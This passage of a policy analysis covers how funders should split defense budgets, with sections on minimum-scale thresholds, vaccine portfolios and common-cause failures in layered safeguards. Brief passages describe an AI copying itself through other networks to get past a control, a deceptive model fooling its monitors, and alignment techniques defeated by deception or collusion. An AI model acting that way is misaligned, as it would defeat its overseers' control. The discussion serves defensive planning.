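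Some defenses work against both deliberate attacks and accidents or natural events. Powell's analysis includes such cases, using bioterrorism and natural disease outbreaks as the example. Suppose disease surveillance would prevent £5 million of losses from natural outbreaks and £5 million from attacks. If 60 percent of the attackers switched to something equally harmful, surveillance would still be worth £7 million. A defense that prevented £10 million of losses from attacks alone would be worth only £4 million after the same switching.

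Loss of control doesn't fit either pattern neatly. No outside attacker chooses between it and hacking or a pathogen, so better cyber defense doesn't push attackers toward it. The metal-detector results are therefore no reason to discount spending on this threat in the same way.

An AI system that pursues a goal against its operators' wishes may look for another route when a control blocks the first. If it can copy itself through either of two networks, closing one may achieve very little. Strict controls at one developer may also drive customers to a less careful competitor. A funder should therefore pay for tests in which the system is free to look for ways around a control, and count only the risk reduction that remains after it has tried.

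## When a defense needs a minimum amount of money to work

Testing whether an AI system can get around its controls takes engineers, computing power and a realistic network to test it on, and a grant that covers only one of these can't fund a test. Such a defense has a minimum effective scale, meaning that it achieves little or nothing below a certain level of spending. Most of the examples so far assumed that each extra pound achieves less than the one before. Below the minimum scale, each extra pound can achieve more than the one before, and the usual rule for dividing a budget can then give the worst possible answer.

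Protection from a defense like this follows an S-shaped curve as spending increases. It barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, and levels off once the defense prevents most of what it can.

### Where thresholds come from

The most familiar reason a defense needs a minimum amount of money is a fixed cost. A half-built vaccine factory, for example, makes no vaccine. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that regulators must also approve each factory separately and that companies must test every step of the manufacturing process.

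Staffing can create a threshold too. Keeping one analyst on watch around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. Two people cover a little under half the week, which gives roughly half the protection if attacks come at random times. But if attackers can tell when nobody is watching, protection stays close to zero until the team covers every hour.

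In a network, each new member can make the others more useful. Ten hospitals that warn each other about attacks form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190, so doubling the membership may at first more than double the benefit.

Vaccination has a well-known coverage threshold. An epidemic starts to shrink once the vaccinated share of the population reaches

(1 − 1/R₀)/v

where R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and v is how well the vaccine prevents transmission. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, use early Covid-19 estimates of 2.2 for R₀ and 0.75 for v. These put the threshold at about 73 percent, which they round to 70. But vaccinating fewer people is far from useless. They cite an estimate that 80 percent of the reduction in deaths comes from vaccinating the first 20 percent of people,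 if the most vulnerable go first. So a threshold for ending an epidemic isn't a threshold for saving lives.

### When equal marginal returns give the worst split

Suppose that spending £x million on either of two identical defenses reduces the expected loss by

f(x) = 100x²/(x² + 100)

Spending £5 million reduces it by 20, £10 million by 50 and £20 million by 80. The marginal return rises until spending reaches £5.8 million and falls after that.

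Dividing £10 million evenly between the two defenses gives a total reduction of 40, the smallest possible from spending the whole budget. The marginal returns are equal at this split, at 6.4 per £1 million, so under the usual rule the funder would keep it. But moving £1 million from one defense to the other lowers the first's reduction by 6.2 and raises the second's by 6.5. Each further million moved adds more than the one before, and putting all £10 million into one defense gives a reduction of 50.

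If B is the budget, the total reduction is f(x) + f(B − x). Equal marginal returns mean that the slope of this total is zero, which is true at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. For the top of a hill, the second derivative has to be negative:

f″(x) + f″(B − x) < 0

Here f″ is the rate at which the marginal return changes, and it is positive while the marginal return is rising. At £5 million each, both terms are positive, so the even split is a local minimum.

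A split that meets this condition may still not be the best, because the condition only ensures that small changes to the split won't improve it. With £13 million, an even split meets the condition and reduces the loss by 59, but spending everything on one defense reduces the loss by 63.

| Budget | Reduction if one defense gets everything | Reduction from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| £10m | 50 | 40 |
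| £14m | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| £15m | 69 | 72 |
| £20m | 80 | 100 |

A small increase in the budget can therefore greatly change the best way to divide it. When the budget rises from £14 million to £15 million, the best amount to spend on the first defense falls from all £14 million to £7.5 million.

A funder can start by treating each defense as either funded at a workable scale or not funded at all. It estimates what each defense costs at that scale, lists the sets of defenses it can afford, and picks the set that reduces the objective most. It then divides any remaining money among the defenses in that set by comparing marginal returns. In the example, a workable scale is about £10 million, where the average reduction per pound is highest.

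Suppose a detection project needs £6 million and prevents a loss of 30, while a software-security project needs £10 million and prevents 45. With £8 million, the funder should choose detection. With £12 million, it should drop detection and fund software security, and with £16 million it can fund both. A department that only added to last year's projects would miss the switch from detection to software security at £10 million.

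### Sampling sites and vaccine factories

How returns change with spending depends on what a defense has to do. In pathogen surveillance, for example, suppose each sampling site has a 20 percent chance of detecting an outbreak in time, independently of the others. If one positive result is enough to raise the alarm, the first site adds the most. But if health officials wait for a second site to confirm the result, a single site is useless.

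| Sites | Chance of an alarm if one positive is enough | Chance if officials need two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% |

With two positives required, the gain from each new site grows until the fifth and starts to shrink after the sixth.

*Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* models networks that test the wastewater of arriving aircraft. It finds that 10 to 20 well-placed sites worldwide are enough for useful early warning of a respiratory disease, and that beyond a critical number, extra sites add less than proportionately. This is good evidence that returns diminish in large networks, but weaker evidence of a minimum scale, which would require a network of five sites to achieve almost nothing.

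The location of the sites also matters. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics* estimates that testing every arriving aircraft at Beijing's main airport would have had a 60 percent chance of detecting the Covid-19 virus by January 22, 2020, compared with 37 percent at Shanghai Pudong. A funder who looked only at the number of sites could conclude that a network was too small when its sites were badly placed.

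Each vaccine factory needs a minimum investment to work, but expanding world capacity has diminishing returns. The time needed to vaccinate a population is its size divided by monthly capacity. If a first doubling of capacity cuts the time from 21 months to 10.5, a second saves only about five more. Athey and colleagues estimate that the first 3 billion courses of annual capacity for Covid-19 vaccines, built before the trials had finished, were worth about $6,200 each. Another 3 billion would have been worth about $870 each, still far more than the $6 to $40 that manufacturers received per course.

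### Operation Warp Speed

The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021. The program concentrated its support on a few candidates but spread them across several technologies.

The selection team started with about 100 vaccine candidates and cut the list to 14, then to eight, according to WGCU News (2021). The plan called for two candidates on each of four platforms, which are technologies that can each produce vaccines against different diseases. The program eventually announced six candidates on three platforms. Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), which no licensed vaccine had used before, two used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions, and two used purified proteins.

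Each vaccine candidate also had to be able to reach a minimum scale. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US government's audit agency, lists the ability to reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021 among the entry criteria. For several candidates, the government paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer took no money up front, but the government promised to buy its vaccine if it succeeded.

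Estimates of the program's cost vary with what they include. GAO reports about $13 billion committed by the end of 2020. The usual total is $18 billion, or about $3 billion per vaccine candidate, while *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the vaccine purchase orders at $29.2 billion.

Two of the six vaccine candidates received emergency authorization in December 2020, and four eventually won US approval. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues cite an estimate that the program's vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months.

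Vaccine production fell well short of the plan. The program's head had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury describes as about ten times too high. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, 32 percent of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. GAO found shortages of factories, materials and skilled staff. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had arrived in a week before the pandemic. Using different vaccine platforms did not protect the program from shortages of supplies that all six vaccines needed.

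The United States ran only one version of this program, so its success doesn't show that a smaller one would have failed. A program with half the money might have produced the same vaccines a few months later, or none.

### How many vaccine candidates to fund

Ahuja and colleagues built a model of this choice, using what experts knew in August 2020. A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels:

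- no problem defeats all Covid-19 vaccines (90 percent chance)
- the platform works (80 percent for established ones, 60 for mRNA, 40 for DNA)
- the candidate's subcategory within the platform works (80 percent)
- the candidate itself works (50 percent in final-stage trials, down to 14 percent before human trials)

A candidate in final-stage trials on an established platform has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8 percent chance of success. Candidates' outcomes are correlated because a failure at a shared level causes every candidate that depends on it to fail. The value of adding a second such candidate therefore depends on which levels it shares with the first.

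| What the second candidate shares with the first | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Platform and subcategory | 43.2% |
| Platform only | 46.1% |
| Only the risk to all vaccines | 48.4% |
| Nothing | 49.3% |

When vaccine candidates' outcomes are correlated, a candidate that is less likely to succeed can be the better purchase. If the funder already has one inactivated-virus vaccine and one viral-vector vaccine, adding an mRNA candidate with a 21.6 percent chance of success raises the chance of at least one success by 10.0 percentage points. A second inactivated-virus vaccine has a 28.8 percent chance of success but would add 9.8 points.

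The best four candidates together have a 65.8 percent chance of at least one success, and the best twenty have an 87.3 percent chance. Adding more candidates can't raise the chance above 90 percent, because there is a 10 percent chance of a problem that would defeat them all. If the chance of that problem were 50 percent, every candidate would add only five-ninths as much, and defenses that don't need a vaccine, such as air cleaning, would look like a better use of money. Correlation within a platform is a reason to spread money across platforms, but a risk common to all vaccines is a reason to spend less on vaccines overall.

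For the United States, the model's best portfolio has 27 candidates, and Athey and colleagues put its cost at more than three times what Warp Speed spent. Chile's has 12, because less income is at stake per person. When Ahuja and colleagues doubled the chance that a whole subcategory fails and halved each candidate's own chance of failing, the US number rose to 30. Together, these changes raised most candidates' overall odds of success, so a better baseline is the run that only halved each candidate's own chance of failing, where the best number was 25. The rise from 25 to 30 suggests that more shared failure calls for more candidates, although part of the increase comes from each candidate's lower odds of success.

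In the model, a vaccine program appears worth having even when it is much smaller than the ideal. Half the ideal budget yields worldwide benefits of $109 per person, compared with $137 for the full budget. If the US budget is halved, the best response is to cut both the number of vaccine candidates (from 27 to 18) and the capacity bought for each. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the United States built 43 percent of the recommended capacity for the vaccines that succeeded and got 70 percent of the benefit.

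However, the model could hardly have shown a threshold, because it treats every unit of capacity as costing the same, with no fixed cost for adding a candidate. With a realistic fixed cost, the best portfolio would have fewer candidates and larger factories. The success rates are also uncertain. Six candidates with a 28.8 percent chance each would produce fewer than two successes on average, but four won approval. Ahuja and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the odds or the correlation, or that the world may have been lucky. Their definition of success also requires rapid large-scale production, which several approved vaccines struggled to achieve.

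If a problem is less urgent than a pandemic, a funder can pay for full-scale projects one after another. Suppose three independent projects each have a 30 percent chance of success. Funding all three at once gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. Funding them in turn and stopping at the first success gives the same chance but pays for only 2.2 projects on average. D'Souza and colleagues recommend this slower approach for research such as finding a cancer cure, where early results can guide later work.

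### Testing a claimed threshold

The head of a laboratory who has asked for £100 million has an incentive to say that £50 million would be useless. If the funder believes this, it must either grant the full amount or refuse the request, and few ministers want to announce a refusal. A funder should therefore ask for evidence that the claimed minimum is real before basing a budget on it.

A pilot can help if it measures results at more than one size. In the surveillance example where officials need two positives, going from 5 sites to 10 raises the chance of an alarm from 26 to 62 percent. The chance more than doubles when spending doubles, which is a sign of a threshold. Where one positive is enough, the same expansion raises the chance only from 67 to 89 percent. A single small pilot that fails is much less informative, because a good defense below its minimum scale can look identical to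 a useless one. Covering one region fully is usually better than covering the whole country thinly.

An engineering reason is often stronger evidence, because outsiders can check it. Anyone can work out that a round-the-clock watch takes five people, and a regulator can confirm what a factory needs for approval. The funder should also ask whether the program could avoid the fixed cost, for example by renting laboratory space or hiring a contract manufacturer.

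The third kind of evidence is a comparable program that failed because it had too little money. The cause matters because well-funded programs fail too, and more money would probably not have saved two vaccines that were abandoned. Australia had contracted to spend $1 billion on a University of Queensland vaccine, but the developers abandoned it because it could make recipients test positive for HIV. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) reports that Merck dropped a federally supported candidate because it did not work well enough.

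Successful programs need the same scrutiny. In *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), Alex Tabarrok, who coauthored the vaccine model, warns against concluding from the program's success that large federal funding can solve other problems as quickly. The key ideas behind mRNA vaccines came from decades of earlier work. A crash program to make AI systems controllable would lack that advantage if researchers don't yet know which methods work.

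I would treat a claimed threshold without any of these kinds of evidence as a request for more money. Even a real threshold matters less when nobody knows where it is. Suppose a defense works only above some level of spending, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and £20 million. Each extra million adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the defense works, so a funder minimizing expected loss has no reason to spend £10 million on one such defense rather than split it between two. If the funder knows that the threshold is between £8 million and £12 million, £10 million on one defense has an even chance of working, while £5 million on each of two has no chance.

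### Dividing the threats among funders

By coordinating, several funders can defend against every threat at a scale that none could reach alone. Suppose three funders have £10 million each, and three threats have defenses with the S-shaped returns above. If every funder runs its own program against every threat, the nine programs get £3.3 million each and prevent losses totaling 90. If each funder takes one threat, the three programs prevent losses totaling 150. Jointly funding three shared programs would achieve the same result, because the loss prevented depends on the size of each program, regardless of who pays for it.

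Funders who share a program can use conditional pledges to avoid paying for a defense too small to work. If a laboratory needs £10 million, for example, four foundations can each promise £3 million on condition that the total reaches £10 million.

The arrangement also has to leave each funder better off than it would be acting alone. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $247 billion from its own vaccine program if it had access to every candidate, and $217 billion if it could buy only five. It would gain only $114 billion from a worldwide program that charged countries in proportion to GDP and distributed vaccines by population. Rich countries would have had a strong reason to stay out, even though poorer ones would have benefited.

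Specializing can leave a threat uncovered if, for example, Britain and the OpenAI Foundation each leave manipulation of information to the other. It also leaves each defense with only one funder, so a cut in that funder's budget could push the program below the minimum scale. Before dividing the threats, funders should publish what they plan to cover and agree how much notice each must give before it withdraws.

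## Finding causes that disable several defenses at once

If one funder pays for several defenses, its withdrawal could weaken all of them. Engineers call the failure of several defenses from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The cause might also be a flood, a faulty software update or a mistake that several designers made separately. Nuclear engineers have spent decades looking for such causes, and a funder can use much of their method.

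Shared causes matter most when the defenses are layers, meaning that they guard against the same threat and harm gets through only if all of them fail. If defenses guard against different threats and the losses add up, making their failures independent doesn't lower the expected loss, but with layers it does. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 and must get past two layers, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. The expected loss per attack is 0.01 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. So a funder that minimizes expected loss should look for causes that could disable several layers at once, even if it gives no extra weight to disasters that happen together.

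### The method in five steps

1. List the defenses, and note which ones are layers against the same threat.
2. List what each defense needs in order to work, such as electricity, software, suppliers, staff and money. Then list what those things need.
3. Mark everything that appears under more than one defense.
4. Estimate the beta factor, the share of a defense's failures that come from a cause which also disables its backups.
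5. Recalculate the chance that all the layers fail together.

For the third step, similarity between defenses is a warning sign that they could fail together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has analysts group components with a high potential for common-cause failure. These components usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two AI monitors that run on the same model under the same maintenance team would belong in one group, even if they watch different networks.

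The fifth step needs only a short formula. If Q is the chance that each of two defenses fails and β is the beta factor, the chance that both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Two defenses can both fail because a shared cause disables them at once or because each fails for a separate reason. If each fails 1 percent of the time and they are independent, both fail 0.01 percent of the time. With a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each defense's failures, the shared cause contributes 0.1 percent and separate failures 0.008 percent. Both then fail about 0.11 percent of the time, about eleven times as often as if they were independent.

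| Beta factor | Two defenses both fail | Three defenses all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

If the defenses are independent, adding a third makes total failure a hundred times rarer. With a beta factor of 0.1, a third defense hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. For failures this rare, the beta factor nearly equals the ordinary correlation between the two failures. The formula assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup. More detailed models cover causes that disable only some of them.

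The fourth step is the hard one. Nuclear analysts can count past failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause parameters for the NRC from failure data through 2020. If a monitoring system had failed 40 times and the same cause had taken down its backup 4 of those times, the estimate would be 0.1. But with so few cases, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.24, which would put the chance of a double failure between 0.04 and 0.24 percent. Most defenses against AI threats don't have even 40 recorded failures, so a funder will usually have to ask experts and work with a range.

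A high estimate of common-cause failure is not necessarily the safe one. The NRC warns that analysts who are unsure which components belong together can overestimate it, which distorts decisions. A funder that made this mistake would pay to separate defenses that were already separate enough.

New information should also change the estimate. When inspectors find a flaw at a nuclear plant that could have affected all the redundant components, NRC analysts adjust the probability of a common-cause failure, and this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the flaw's estimated risk. Similarly, a funder that finds a flaw in one AI monitor should assume the other monitors may share it until someone has checked them.

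### The generators at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high hit the site, which could withstand less than 6 meters. The water flooded the basements where most of the generators stood, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

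Only one generator kept supplying power. Two others survived the flood, but the water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the plant. An analyst who checked only where the generators stood would have counted those two as safe. The second step therefore has to include what the dependencies themselves depend on.

If each of 12 generators failed independently 1 percent of the time, the probability of all 12 failing together would be one in a trillion trillion. Calculations like this aren't believable, because a flood that disables all 12 is far more likely. When a calculated risk is that small, the analyst should stop improving the generators in the model and look for causes of failure that the model leaves out.

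The earthquake also created the need for backup power and caused the tsunami that destroyed the backup. An advance in AI could likewise create the need for a defense and disable it. A model capable enough to hide its intentions from its developers would make loss of control more likely, and it might also fool the AI monitors meant to catch it. A monitor's failure rate in ordinary use would then be a poor guide to how often it would miss such a model.

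### Programs written by people who never met

Fukushima's generators shared a site, so separating them would have helped. Separation does less against mistakes that people tend to make even when they work independently. Engineers proposed N-version programming for critical software, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's answer. The expected benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

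Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million random cases.

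The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently.

One pair of versions was far from independent. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on every one of those cases. If the two had been independent, they would have failed together less than once in the million cases. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, but several other versions would have been nearly perfect. A single beta factor for "independent teams" would have hidden this difference.

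About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Some students forgot, for example, that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Different backgrounds didn't prevent these shared faults, because the difficulty was in the problem itself. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond the one small problem they used. They concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

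AI has made it much easier to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

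Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' average would have been below one. Voting helped most against the rare very unreliable program, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. A funder can therefore expect a second or third version to help, but far less than it would calculate by multiplying the failure rates together.

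### The CrowdStrike outage

A defense can itself be the shared cause of failure. Many large organizations protect their computers with CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed the Windows computers that installed it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, while the code that used it supplied only 20. Several rounds of testing were supposed to act as layers of defense, but they missed the problem because they shared an assumption with the software they tested. The test rules accepted any value in the last field, so it never had to be read. The program that checked each update before release was also written as if 21 inputs would arrive. When a new rule did read the 21st input, the computer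 tried to read data beyond the end of the list and crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. The share of hospitals affected was much larger. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions that day at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it had data on, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly served patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring fetuses. The data came from scans of hospitals' internet-connected systems that the researchers were already running to detect ransomware attacks.

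The researchers watched from outside, so they couldn't confirm what happened to patients, and some of the disruptions may have had other causes. But one of their two measures found 128 outages that day, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks.

The gap between 1 percent and 34 percent shows that a supplier's share of all computers is a poor measure of how many essential services depend on it, so a funder could be misled by relying on that share in the third step. Hospitals in the same region also back each other up, since ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but this backup is weaker when neighboring hospitals use the same security software.

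### AI models that make the same mistakes

Buying models from different companies is an obvious way to make AI defenses more independent. This protects against one company's service going down, but less well against an error that the models share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

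| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés and job descriptions matched in 1,800 pairs. The models' ratings also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction as each other.

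Models from the same company agreed slightly more in their errors. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added another 8. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Defenders will want to buy the two best models available, but those models are more likely to make the same errors.

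These percentages measure how alike two models' errors are once both have erred. They are not beta factors, which depend on how often the second model errs when the first does. A simulation in the same study comes closer to what a funder needs. Twenty employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If they ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Part of this increase is justified agreement about weak applicants, but the result shows that 20 AI screens may add little to one.

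How a defense combines the models' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the paper concludes that voting can't recover those answers because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. A warning system can instead send a case to a human expert whenever any model flags it. This makes it possible to catch threats that only one model detects, but it also produces more false alarms.

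### Techniques for keeping AI under control

AI developers rely on several layers of safety techniques to prevent loss of control, an approach engineers call defense in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their example has ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. If a shared cause accounted for even a tenth of each technique's failures (a beta factor of 0.1), all ten would fail together 1 percent of the time.

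They compared seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces most of those ratings with another model's.
- Weak-to-strong generalization has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.
- Debate has two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
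- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it. Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. AI capability may jump suddenly or become too great for the technique to handle. A model may learn early in training to deceive its developers. Several models may collude. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A model that behaves well in training may behave dangerously in new situations.

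| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
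| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

Here "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. Dung and Mai's text is more pessimistic than their summary table for three of the "unclear" entries: capability for Scientist AI, and deception and collusion for iterated amplification.

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses, so a company that uses all three has much less protection than it would from three techniques with separate weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate can expose the deception that may defeat representation engineering, and representation engineering resists most of the conditions that may defeat debate.

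Dung and Mai conclude that this pair prevents almost all the failures. But both techniques remain vulnerable to dangerous behavior in new situations, so they still share one cause of failure. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no shared "yes" in the table, but nobody yet knows whether developers could combine them.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the cluster's weaknesses but are expensive. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly financed projects would be better placed to pursue them. A government or foundation therefore has a reason to fund research on such a technique even if it is no better than the usual ones, because it is less likely to fail when they do.

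The evidence for this is theoretical. Dung and Mai, who published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, call their analysis exploratory. They chose a sample of techniques and conditions, and left out monitoring and safety testing. A "yes" in the table means a failure is possible but doesn't indicate how likely it is, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from it. The table is most useful for deciding which combinations to test first.

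### What defenses against the four threats share

The same method works across a whole budget. The next table applies its third step to four of the defenses described earlier. The entries are judgments about how such programs would probably work, and a funder would have to check them with the people who run each program.

| Defense | AI and cloud suppliers | Cryptography | Emergency staff | Public trust | One government's support |
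|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection and response | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Cameras that sign photographs | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
| Detecting uncontrolled AI agents | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |

**AI and cloud suppliers.** Having two AI suppliers protects the British biosecurity laboratory if one of them suspends access. But both might rent computers from the same cloud provider, and their models might overlook the same signs of an engineered pathogen. To find out, the laboratory needs to check the suppliers' contracts for a shared cloud provider and run tests that plant known warning signs, counting how often both models miss them.

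All four defenses probably need cryptography, which keeps messages secret and proves who sent a file. Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so careful programming alone would not remove them. The companies did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

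A way to forge digital signatures could weaken defenses against several threats at once. An attacker could give a fake photograph a seemingly valid mark of authenticity or pass off a malicious program as an official software update. A laboratory could no longer be sure who had sent an outbreak warning.

The remedy is to move to newer standards that US officials chose to resist quantum computers. According to the statement, these standards rest on different mathematical principles and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had called for a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

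If everyone adopts the same new standards, though, everyone will share any flaws in them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but newer methods have been tested for less time. One precaution is to protect a message with both an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If the old method had a 20 percent chance of failing over some period and the new one an independent 2 percent chance, the chance of both failing would be 0.4 percent. However, using both makes every system somewhat slower and more complicated.

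A shared emergency team can fail even when it is working properly, because two emergencies may need it at once. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If attackers hit several of these in one week, the victims might all call the same few specialists.

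Threat correlation determines how often this happens. Suppose one team can handle either of two emergencies but not both, and each has a 10 percent chance of occurring. The team falls short 1 percent of the time if the emergencies are independent, and 3.2 percent of the time in the earlier model with a correlation of 0.5. A second team is therefore worth about three times as much in the second case. The beta factor covers breakdowns but not overload, so a funder should also check each shared resource against a scenario in which everyone needs it at once.

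**Public trust.** Vaccination works only if enough people agree to it. With the early Covid-19 figures above, an epidemic starts to shrink when about 73 percent of people have had the vaccine. If 80 percent are willing and a manipulation campaign persuades an eighth of them to refuse, coverage stops at 70 percent. Manipulation has then weakened a defense against pandemics, so the link between the two threats matters even to a funder that minimizes expected loss.

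Programs that depend on one government can all lose their funding at once. Britain's Treasury announced all six of its AI security funding lines within a week, and one later decision could cut them all. Suppose each of four programs has a 10 percent chance of losing its money, and half of that chance comes from a policy change that would cut all four. The chance that all four lose their money is then about 5 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the cuts were independent. To reduce this risk, a foundation could pay for part of each program, or the government could sign contracts that run past the next election. Long contracts would, however, make it harder to move money when a new threat appears.

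### When an attacker makes failures coincide

The analysis so far assumes that failures occur at stable frequencies. But an intelligent attacker can look for ways through each layer and then use them all on the same day, even if the layers share nothing and would almost never fail together by chance. OscarD's *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) concludes that one very secure layer can be better than many weaker ones, because a capable enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort.

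Differences in attackers' skill are enough to produce this effect. Suppose each layer stops 90 percent of ordinary attackers but only 10 percent of experts, and experts make up 5 percent of all attackers. One layer lets through 14 percent of attacks. Two layers would let through 2 percent if they failed independently, but they let through 5 percent, and four-fifths of those attacks come from experts. A third layer lowers the figure only to 3.7 percent. A single layer that stopped 97 percent of both groups would let through 3 percent, less than all three layers combined.

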